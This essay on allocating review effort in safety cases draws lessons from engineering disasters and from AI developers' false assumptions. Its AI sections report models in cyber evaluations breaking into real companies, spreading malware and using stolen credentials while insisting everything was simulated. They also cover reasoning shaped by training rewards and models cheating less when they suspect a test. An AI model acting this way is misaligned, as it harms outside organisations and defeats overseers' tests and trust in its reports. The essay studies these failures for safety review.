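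FlightGlobal reported that in the mid-1980s people had identified the fire threat from the Nimrod's frequent fuel leaks, but then underestimated or forgot it. Haddon-Cave thought that a burst hot air duct on another Nimrod in 2004 should have been a wake-up call.

Finding out that the safety case was unfinished would have taken very little time. If 40% of the hazards were open, a reviewer who looked up five at random had a 92% chance of finding at least one open. Assessing H73 properly would have taken longer, perhaps some weeks, but that is a small part of a four-year project.

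### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) traces the fault to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. Part of the guidance software aligned the instruments before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

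Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. A number related to that velocity became too large for the software to convert, and the guidance computer shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup computer had failed about a twentieth of a second earlier for the same reason.

The backup could not protect against this cause because both computers ran the same software. Lions found a bias throughout the programme towards dealing with random failures, and a view that software should be considered correct until shown to be faulty.

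The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values low enough. This reasoning was wrong for the horizontal variable. The Lions report found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the guidance system.

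The partners had therefore discussed the assumption and agreed to it, but the source code gave no justification for it. Lions concluded that the volume of documents had hidden it from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. He mentions nobody who questioned it.

A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the Ariane 5 fault. The project had also planned to include the real guidance units in its full simulations, using the cheaper of two methods, but dropped the plan in 1992. The Lions report doesn't give the cost of either test. A reviewer who had thought to compare the rocket's expected velocity with the software's limit could probably have done so in a day.

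### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that automatically lowered the nose in some circumstances. In October 2018 and March 2019 it did so repeatedly when it should not have, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Boeing accepted in its safety argument that MCAS might activate by mistake. BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet* reports that Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration had concluded that pilots would react in time to counteract it. Boeing therefore rated a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". This rating required a less rigorous failure analysis than a worse one would have, and made it easier to justify using one sensor.

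A weakness of setting rigour by the possible harm is that an optimistic assumption about people can reduce checking, including the checking that might have shown the assumption was wrong. In the carmakers' scheme, a fault with the highest severity and exposure is at level D if most drivers could not control it, but only level B if almost any driver could.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in simulators, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the tests reproduced the movement of the nose without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*, which summarises the findings of an international panel of aviation authorities. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that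 they knew too little about MCAS.

The assumption about reaction time was written down, and people inside Boeing had seen evidence against it. Federal guidance allowed pilots four seconds to respond. The US House Transportation Committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer also asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

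A better check would have been to test ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a failed sensor and all the alarms it sets off. That might have taken a few weeks to arrange and run, since Boeing already had the simulators.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi plant's safety depended on an estimate of the highest tsunami that could reach it. Its operator, TEPCO, estimated 5.7 metres in 2002 and raised this to 6.1 metres in 2009. Four of the six reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 was 14 to 15 metres high there and flooded the electrical equipment needed to cool the reactors.

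TEPCO had already calculated a height close to this in 2008, when it estimated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the plant, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). The company did not build the estimate into its defences. It regarded the figure as a trial calculation based on an unproven theory about where large earthquakes could occur, and asked a committee of civil engineers to study the question. It gave the figure to the regulator four days before the tsunami.

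Outsiders had also raised doubts. In 2009 the earthquake researcher Yukinobu Okamura told a government panel that TEPCO had neglected evidence of a very large tsunami on that coast in 869. The panel was reviewing the plant's resistance to earthquakes, and the regulator had left tsunamis for a later stage. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's investigation commission, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people should have foreseen.

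The design height was written down and based on a calculation, so a reviewer would not have needed much imagination to question it. Checking it only required running a model with a different earthquake. Acting on the result would have been expensive, because TEPCO would have had to build a high seawall, make rooms watertight or move equipment uphill. This may be why the company treated the estimate as a reason for more study. A value-of-information calculation assumes that the decision-maker will act on bad news, but TEPCO did not change the plant in the nearly three years between the estimate and the accident.

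### Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA had classed the seal as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights and were working on the problem. In July 1985 one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo that a failure could kill the crew.

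The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers discussed it among themselves, and the company withdrew its objection. It was about 36°F (2°C) at the launch site the next morning.

The review effort had therefore gone to the right component, but the people studying it still missed a simple comparison. Their charts that night showed the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage and left out those without any. The presidential commission that investigated the accident put the two groups together:

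| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |

Seven of the 24 flights had damage. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven is the number of ways to choose four flights from the seven, divided by the number of ways to choose four from all 24:

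35 / 10,626 ≈ 0.003

This calculation takes minutes. A reviewer with a fixed number of days might have skipped the seal because so many people were already working on it, and so missed the most useful hour of work available.

Better statistics might not have stopped the launch. Thiokol's head of engineering later testified that he felt pressured to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas NASA normally expected its contractors to prove that a launch was safe. Under the usual rule, the engineers' doubts should have been enough to stop it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the longer process behind the decision "normalisation of deviance". Pennington describes it as recording strong signs of trouble and then explaining them away, and gives the foam that broke off the shuttle Columbia as another example.

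### What each approach would probably have caught

No inquiry tested the five ways of dividing review effort, so the following ratings are judgements made with hindsight. They assume a competent reviewer with a few weeks and access to the project's documents and staff.

| Accident | Value of information | Every component | What the case leaves out | Random checks | Informed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
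| Nimrod | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Ariane 5 | Possible | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Possible |
| 737 MAX | Possible | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Fukushima | Possible | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |

Ranking by value of information does worst on the Nimrod because it would have started from the project team's beliefs. The leader of the ministry's team said they had graded the explosion as "improbable", according to Army Technology. If the estimated probability was low enough, the hazard would have stayed low on the list even with 14 deaths at stake. The method might have done better on Ariane 5 if the reviewer had used risk achievement worth, which depends on the damage a failure would cause. The unprotected variable could stop both guidance computers, so it would have ranked near the top however confident the engineers were about the margin.

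Examining every component would have exposed H73 as an open hazard. It might not have caught the Ariane 5 fault, because the engineers had already considered all seven variables and had a reason for leaving three unprotected. A reviewer would have had to ask for the data behind that reason. The Lions report recommended this kind of review, in which outsiders examine the substance of an argument instead of confirming that someone has verified it.

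Random checks work when faults are widespread, as they were in the Nimrod case. In each of the other three cases, one false assumption was decisive, and a random sample from thousands of documents would very probably have missed it.

Looking for what a case leaves out gets the highest rating in every row, but this rating also benefits most from hindsight. RAND's question of what would have to be true for a plan to work leads straight to the fault in each accident, and it's easy to pick out the right condition when you already know the fault. A reviewer who asked this question about Ariane 5 in 1995 would have produced a long list, and the horizontal velocity during the first 40 seconds might have been far down it.

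The four accidents also give only limited support to the idea that decisive faults are unwritten. TEPCO's design height was written down, as were the pilots' reaction time and hazard H73. The reasoning about Ariane 5's variables was agreed jointly, and outside reviewers couldn't readily see it. The only clear example of an unwritten assumption is the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, which stopped people from looking at a listed hazard. When reviewers look for what a case takes for granted, they should therefore include any written assumption that has no recent evidence behind it.

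In three of the four accidents, somebody already had evidence of the problem. This is a reason to use an informed opponent, or just to ask staff in private what worries them. An interview takes an hour or two, so a reviewer could have talked to ten engineers and test pilots in a few days.

Any of the five approaches could have led a reviewer to Challenger's seal. Informed opponents of the launch named the right component for roughly the right reason, but they lost the argument. A reviewer who expects a similar dispute may want to spend part of the time before a check getting the decision-maker to write down which result would stop the release. If Thiokol and NASA had agreed months earlier not to launch below 53°F without new test data, the managers would have had to break a rule to go ahead.

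### What a list of disasters leaves out

Inquiries investigate faults that got past reviewers, so their findings are a poor guide to where faults are most common. Suppose a group of projects has 1,000 serious faults, 900 in components that reviewers examine and 100 in things they take for granted. Reviewers catch 95% of the first kind and 20% of the second, which leaves 45 of the first and 80 of the second. If every remaining fault is equally likely to cause an accident, 64% of accidents will come from things reviewers took for granted, although only 10% of the original faults were there.

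An inquiry into one of those accidents might reasonably recommend more work on assumptions. Whether that would help depends on what reviewers give up to do it. If they catch 50% of the second kind of fault but only 90% of the first, they miss 50 of the second and 90 of the first, and the total rises from 125 to 140. If the catch rate for the first kind drops only to 94%, the total falls to 104. Accident reports contain almost no information about how much worse routine checking gets when it loses a few days.

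Lions writes that in a programme the size of Ariane 5, the review process successfully handles "literally thousands" of problems and potential failures. Problems fixed this way, such as an error in a wiring diagram, don't lead to inquiries.

Hindsight is a separate problem. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew an event's outcome thought it had been more likely all along, and didn't notice that the knowledge had influenced them. Ariane 5's engineers left three variables unprotected. Lions reports faulty reasoning about only one of them, and nothing distinguished that variable from the other two before the launch.

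After an accident, investigators look for a memo that predicted it, and in a large organisation they often find one. They have no reason to collect the warnings that turned out to be wrong. If a project produces 200 serious warnings and each takes five days to investigate, following up all of them takes 1,000 days. Consulting an informed opponent saves time only if that person's warnings are right much more often than average.

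These accidents are also famous, partly because they make good lessons. ONR, for example, encourages its nuclear inspectors to read the Nimrod review. Wilkinson objects that critics of safety cases give the Nimrod failure far more attention than the research that points the other way. He has a point, since a badly run safety case is weak evidence about well-run ones. A comparison of projects that divided their review effort differently would help, but safety engineers don't have one. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that, for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective or worth their cost.

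### Faults in safety arguments that had not failed

Researchers can avoid selecting for disaster by examining safety cases regardless of what later happened to the systems. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that readers without specialist knowledge could follow. Two concerned European air traffic, and the third concerned a radioactive waste store in Switzerland. Two of the researchers independently read each argument and marked reasoning they thought was faulty, then agreed on a final list.

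| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic control across Europe | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fault in the first case was evidence that did not support the claim above it. One claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Three of the four statements beneath it recorded only that somebody had specified parts of the training. A reviewer could have confirmed all three without learning whether the training would work.

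Of the 45 faults in the three cases, Greenwell and colleagues classed only five as the omission of key evidence. Another two were arguments that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, which ignored the handover of aircraft between regions. These results give some support to reading the written argument carefully, since most of the faults were visible in the text. But the reviewers were studying the form of the argument, and people who don't know a field are unlikely to notice a missing hazard, so the method would have found few omissions even if there were many.

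The two reviewers also found mostly different faults. In the first case, 15 of the 29 faults were repetitions of one bad inference, which reviewer A stopped marking after the first few. Counting that inference once leaves 15 different faults, and it is the only one both reviewers found. Reviewer A, who had more experience with logic, found 11 that B missed, and B found three that A missed. So little overlap suggests that many more faults remained, although one shared fault is too few to usefully estimate how many. Adding a second reader may therefore be a better use of time than asking the first to read the argument again.

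Regulators' experience covers more safety cases but doesn't include counts of each fault. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has reviewed many safety cases, and the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for military aviation, lists the problems the Executive found in poor ones. Some contained unjustified and implicit assumptions, and some missed major hazards, so nobody studied them. Others made assertions without arguing for them, used data of uncertain origin, or dealt badly with software and human behaviour. Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX would both fit that last description. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts real reasons for doubting safety cases into types.

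Lists like these are useful prompts, but a reviewer with ten days needs to know which types of fault tend to reverse a conclusion. Greenwell and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether the systems they read about were safe, so any of the 45 faults they found might have been harmless. To find out, someone would have to repair each argument and check whether its conclusion still held.

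## AI safety assumptions that were taken as given and proved false

Greenwell and colleagues never learned whether the faults they marked would have changed a conclusion. AI developers have some evidence on this. Since 2025, they have found that three of their assumptions were false, at least for some models, and have had to decide whether their safety claims still held. They had assumed that test environments are cut off from the internet, that training rewards have not shaped what a model writes in its reasoning, and that a model behaves the same way when it suspects it is being tested. Many claims relied on each assumption, so a false one could make several parts of a safety case fail together.

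Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published detailed accounts of its mistakes. That doesn't mean it makes more of them than its competitors.

### That test environments are cut off from the internet

Testers measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks by switching off its safeguards and asking it to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The network must be closed, because the model will try to attack whatever it can reach.

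In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, a misconfiguration had left the network open, although the prompts told the models that they had no internet access. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the models reached real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
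- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. It kept stating that everything was simulated.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

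Every prompt included the assumption as a statement of fact. People relied on it both to keep the exercises safe and to interpret the results. A transcript of a model attacking a company looks like a successful test if the company is fictional, so a reader who trusted the prompt had little reason to raise an alarm.

The incidents also bear on the claim that Anthropic would notice if its models were behaving very badly. thezvi objected that the company had not noticed them until it went looking. thezvi's post treats all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search as having had open access, when they only might have had it. The criticism is still fair, because the earliest incident happened in January and Anthropic did not find it until August.

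On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. By 30 July it had managed to contact two affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

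Trying to reach the internet from inside each environment before the first run would have taken minutes. It would have exposed Anthropic's misconfiguration but not OpenAI's problem, because OpenAI's environment was closed until the models found a way out. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment, because an instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

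Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April, in which about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work and the company set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The drive missed evaluations, especially those that partners ran. Anthropic had largely relied on the configuration of the environment as the single layer of defence for these. A decision analyst who started from the staff's beliefs might well have made the same choice, because a sealed network full of fictional companies seems a low priority for scarce review days.

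#### How the explanation changed

Anthropic first explained the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been misinformed and so, "arguably reasonably", mistook real systems for simulated ones. The company was cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped on its own.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and now found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Its staff had edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and rerun the model from points in the original transcript. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had no meaningful effect on its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context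 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The internal research model's case, which had been encouraging, also looked weaker because that model continued its attack in most reruns.

Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. The first explanation also rested on an assumption, and checking that one took weeks of experiments instead of minutes.

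A separate incident at AISI supports the second explanation. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, as it normally did at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project.

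Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed that case with simulated responses. They took the model's summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked directly, that an attack was out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

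A sealed network would therefore have prevented the harm, but the model would still have been willing to cause it. A reviewer who checked only the network would have judged the test's safety correctly without learning anything about the model.

Some of the milder actions that Anthropic disclosed in October involved US government agency websites. The company considered the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This time, the mistaken assumption seems to have been that models with internet access would respect the restrictions they met, and testing the connection could not have corrected that assumption.

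### That rewards have not shaped the model's written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. During training, a reward function scores the model's work, and the model learns to do more of what scores well. If the function also penalises suspicious thoughts in the reasoning, the model may stop having them, or it may only stop writing them down. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the reward function's input.

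Much of a modern safety case depends on its assumptions being true. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low. One of its three general claims, which it used across the separate pathways to harm, was that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic's August 2026 report similarly relies on the claim that the company's models lack strong covert capabilities. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many other claims would fail if this one did.

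This assumption was on the checklist that METR asked Anthropic to complete for the pilot report, so nobody had to think of it unprompted. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure "may not have been negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic then revised parts of the report.

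One follow-up question was enough to correct the record, but it didn't correct the process. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists the later errors, and the August 2026 risk report added another figure, which the trading platform Webull reported:

| Models | Disclosed | Reasoning exposed to rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | October 2025 | No share given |
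| Opus 4.6 | At the model's release | A small number of episodes, mostly near the end of training |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 8% of chains of thought |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | August 2026 | At least 2.7% of episodes |

An episode is one attempt at a training task. The error behind the 8% figure went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The fall from 8% to 2.7% is less reassuring than it looks, because the first figure counts chains of thought, while the second counts episodes and is a lower bound. Neither figure measures how strongly the reasoning affected the rewards. A reward function that has access to the reasoning but scores only whether a program runs would put little pressure on that reasoning, while one that penalizes anything suspicious could teach concealment even if it applied to a much smaller share of training.

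Some invented numbers show why concealment would matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous aim, and that a model with such an aim would reveal it in its reasoning 90% of the time. If reviewers find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If training has cut the disclosure rate to 50%, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 2.6%, which is about five times as high. Nobody has measured how much exposing 8% of a model's reasoning changes the disclosure rate, and the effect may be very small.

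Redwood Research attributes the exposure in Opus 4 to miscommunication. Anthropic traced the accidental training on reasoning it found in 2026 to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments, where messy code had accumulated. The company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for various faults. It now aims to keep exposure below 0.1% of episodes.

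Redwood Research's main criticism is that Anthropic, after finding the second error in the table, should have reworked its development process so that the error could not happen again. ONR advises its nuclear inspectors that a fault in a sample is rarely an isolated case, and a reviewer following that advice would have made the same demand.

A random check would have worked well here. At an exposure rate of 8%, a reviewer who picked 36 episodes at random and looked at the exact text the reward function received would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one that included the reasoning. The same chance would require 110 episodes at a rate of 2.7% and about 3,000 at the new target of 0.1%, which a program could compare automatically. Each stage of training and each kind of environment would need its own sample, because a sample spread over the whole run could miss an error confined to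 the last few days. Reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the software that passed the reasoning to the reward function.

### That a model behaves the same when it suspects a test

This was assumption C in the extended four-component example. Real safety cases also depend on it, because they use tests to support their claims about a model's abilities, its honesty and the effectiveness of the monitors.

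Developers had written down and debated this assumption. METR objected in 2025 that Anthropic was overstating how far it could rule out the effect of evaluation awareness, because a model might learn to recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The August 2026 risk report claims that such awareness only partly undermines the assessments. Anthropic has treated it as a residual doubt, in the language of Assurance 2.0.

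The doubt has grown as models have improved. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own figure for the model is 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

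These two figures measure different things. AISI's is the share of cases in which the model considered the possibility. Anthropic's comes from tools that examine the model's internal activity, and a judge model counts a transcript only if the awareness seems to have shaped one of the model's choices. But cheema points out that Anthropic has published little or nothing about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

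#### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model could recognise every test and still behave the same as it does when it isn't being tested, and Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave this way. How often a model recognises tests therefore doesn't show how it behaves outside them. Similarly, counting the drivers who notice a speed camera doesn't show how fast they drive on other roads, because some may slow down for the camera while others may already have been driving at the limit.

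A model's belief that it is being tested can also make it more or less likely to act harmfully, depending on what kind of test it thinks it is in. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. A model may be more willing to attack if it thinks nothing is real. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that awareness of an *alignment* evaluation, where the model suspects its conduct is being judged, generally leads models not to attack.

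The clearest measurement of the effect comes from a small, recent experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Peralice gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then repeated it with one line added to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
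|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model hardly reacted, while the newer one cheated about a fifth as often. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, which looked less like a trap. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison uses only one cue, the one that had seemed most telling in earlier tests.

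These figures show why recognition alone is hard to interpret. Let *a* be the share of tests in which the model suspects that someone is testing it, *r* its rate of bad behaviour when it does, and *s* the rate when it does not. The tests will measure a rate of

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

Suppose *a* is 0.96, and take peralice's two columns as *s* and *r*. The measured rate for Fable 5.1 would be 0.96 × 53% + 0.04 × 57%, or about 53%, close to the 57% we would see from an unsuspecting model. For Fable 5.2 it would be 0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34%, or about 8%, compared with 34% from an unsuspecting model. So at the same level of recognition, the tests are nearly right for Fable 5.1 but understate the problem fourfold for Fable 5.2. The true gap could be larger, because Fable 5.2 may have been suspicious in some runs without the extra line.

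Earlier evidence suggests a smaller effect. In its report on Opus 4.6, quoted by the news site Upstox, Anthropic found that when the model suspected it was being tested, this had a "moderate effect" on its alignment-related actions and generally made it more compliant. Anthropic did not think this kept the company from learning about important problems, because it had improved its tests, had tools for examining the model's internal activity and had watched the model in pilot use.

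Developers and outside testers now disagree about how much of the recent improvement in behaviour is real. In AISI's replay of the attack, six of the seven models frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that it would cause harm. Opus 5.5 did not, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic puts more weight on better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Its own experiments give this some support, since adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. However, the model may have recognised that test as well, so the result can't settle the disagreement.

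Developers could have looked for the effect sooner. Running existing tests with and without a cue takes days, and they could have done it routinely for each new model. Measuring how a model behaves when it suspects nothing is much harder. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. If transcripts show suspicion in 96% of test cases, a reviewer needs about 7,500 transcripts to get 300 that show none, and the model may have been suspicious in some of those 300 without mentioning it.

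Fixing the first assumption may also make the third less safe to rely on. A test with no internet access can't harm outsiders, but it is less realistic, which could make it easier for a model to recognise. Developers can recover some of the lost realism by studying records of ordinary use.

### What happened to the risk ratings

Anthropic's overall rating of the risk from misaligned models has changed only slightly as these assumptions proved false. In October 2025, after the correction about Opus 4, Anthropic rated the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, acknowledged errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security and called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". thezvi reports that Anthropic thought its claims supported "very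 low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

The isolation incidents can't explain that last change, because the August report covers events only up to 15 July, before Anthropic found the incidents. In September the company called them serious and said they had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known faults could be. It did not regard them as a new kind of misalignment, and it thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude is not instructed to carry out a cyberattack.

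In 2025, METR also kept its conclusion that the risk from Opus 4 was low. The discovery about training pressure made METR less confident in what the chain of thought could show, but the conclusion did not depend on the false assumption. It was based mainly on the model not being very capable and on earlier models having given no sign of trouble.

That second line gets weaker with each model generation. Anthropic wrote in April that its errors posed no significant safety risk for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models. The same assumption can therefore be harmless in one safety case and decisive in the next. A reviewer who skips it because last year's conclusion held despite its failure is relying on a result that applied to last year's model.

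The ratings may also be too coarse to show a change in risk. If "very low" covered everything from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the risk could rise fiftyfold and still be rated "very low". So we can't tell from an unchanged rating whether a false assumption had no effect on the risk or changed it within the same category.

Narrower conclusions did change. Anthropic had treated its cyber tests as safe to run without safeguards, but it stopped them the day it started investigating. How useful it was to check the internet connection depended on the decision being made. The result might not have affected whether to release Mythos 5, but no other check was more useful for deciding whether to start that night's test.

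## What outside reviews of AI safety cases found, and with how much effort

Since October 2025, outside reviewers have published at least six reviews of AI safety cases or parts of them. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in five of these, and a separate team examined a case by Google DeepMind. Some reviewers had only the written text, while others spent months with internal data, so the reviews give some idea of what each kind of effort produces.

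### Asking the developer to confirm assumptions

METR officially began its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report on 20 August 2025 and published the review ten weeks later. A small team had the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team and some unpublished test data. The team could also question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel.

Near the start, the team wrote an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that it expected to be load-bearing for its own assessment. It asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each one and to explain briefly why. Most of them concern facts that only the developer would know. For example:

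- nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability;
- METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best Anthropic had seen;
- the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next, where nobody could read its reasoning;
- training had not directly penalised the model for writing about scheming or deception in its reasoning;
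- nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in its training;
- Anthropic had shared everything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

Several of these are versions of the assumption that the model performed at its full ability in the tests (E in the four-component example). METR couldn't have checked them by reading the report more carefully. Asking about them took METR little time because Anthropic had to find the answers. Reviewers can also reuse much of the list for other models, and METR had already used a similar list with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5.

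The accuracy of the answers depends on the developer's knowledge and honesty. METR therefore asked Anthropic to let its employees read them, and got permission to interview staff who had not yet read them. By the time of publication it had interviewed one person and found no substantial inconsistencies, which is weak evidence that the answers are accurate. If a typical employee had a 20% chance of knowing about a false answer and mentioning it, ten interviews would have an 89% chance of exposing it.

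After reading the answers and the unredacted report, METR asked for more detail on five subjects:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| How Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors | Anthropic shared evidence |
| A "deceptive AI" persona seen in early versions of the model | Anthropic shared evidence |
| The increase between models in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms | Anthropic shared estimates that METR could not directly verify |
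| Training pressure on the model's written reasoning | Anthropic investigated and corrected its first answer |
| Whistleblowing about the report or the work behind it | Anthropic said it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage |

Only the question about training pressure turned up a mistake, but METR couldn't have known that beforehand, and five questions take little effort to ask. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of misbehaviour by AI models, but dropped the idea because it judged the behaviours too different from those the monitors look for. A decision analyst would have skipped that test for the same reason.

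An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with the report. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, after Anthropic had dealt with many of the objections. Some of the remaining issues were new, so the drop isn't an exact measure of progress. Like the Baconian score, these figures also count a trivial doubt and a serious one equally.

METR did not think any of the issues would change the report's main conclusion. Two of the three significant ones concerned whether the model could hide bad motives or recognise tests without showing it in its reasoning. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions that sabotage would require. METR thought the report's argument might depend on this judgement, because a current model might be capable of some kinds of sabotage if the developer took no precautions.

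One of the minor issues is more useful for dividing effort. METR asked Anthropic to identify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. A reviewer could start with the items on such a list. The developer is well placed to write it, but a reviewer who checked nothing else would miss the problems the developer had missed.

### One doubtful claim and one missing claim

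The next review took three weeks. Anthropic shared a draft of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with METR on 11 February 2026. METR returned a first review on 25 February, Anthropic revised the report, and METR finished an updated review on 4 March. METR asked more than two dozen questions, some of which led to several rounds of replies.

The report relied on four general claims:

1. Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own.
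2. Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
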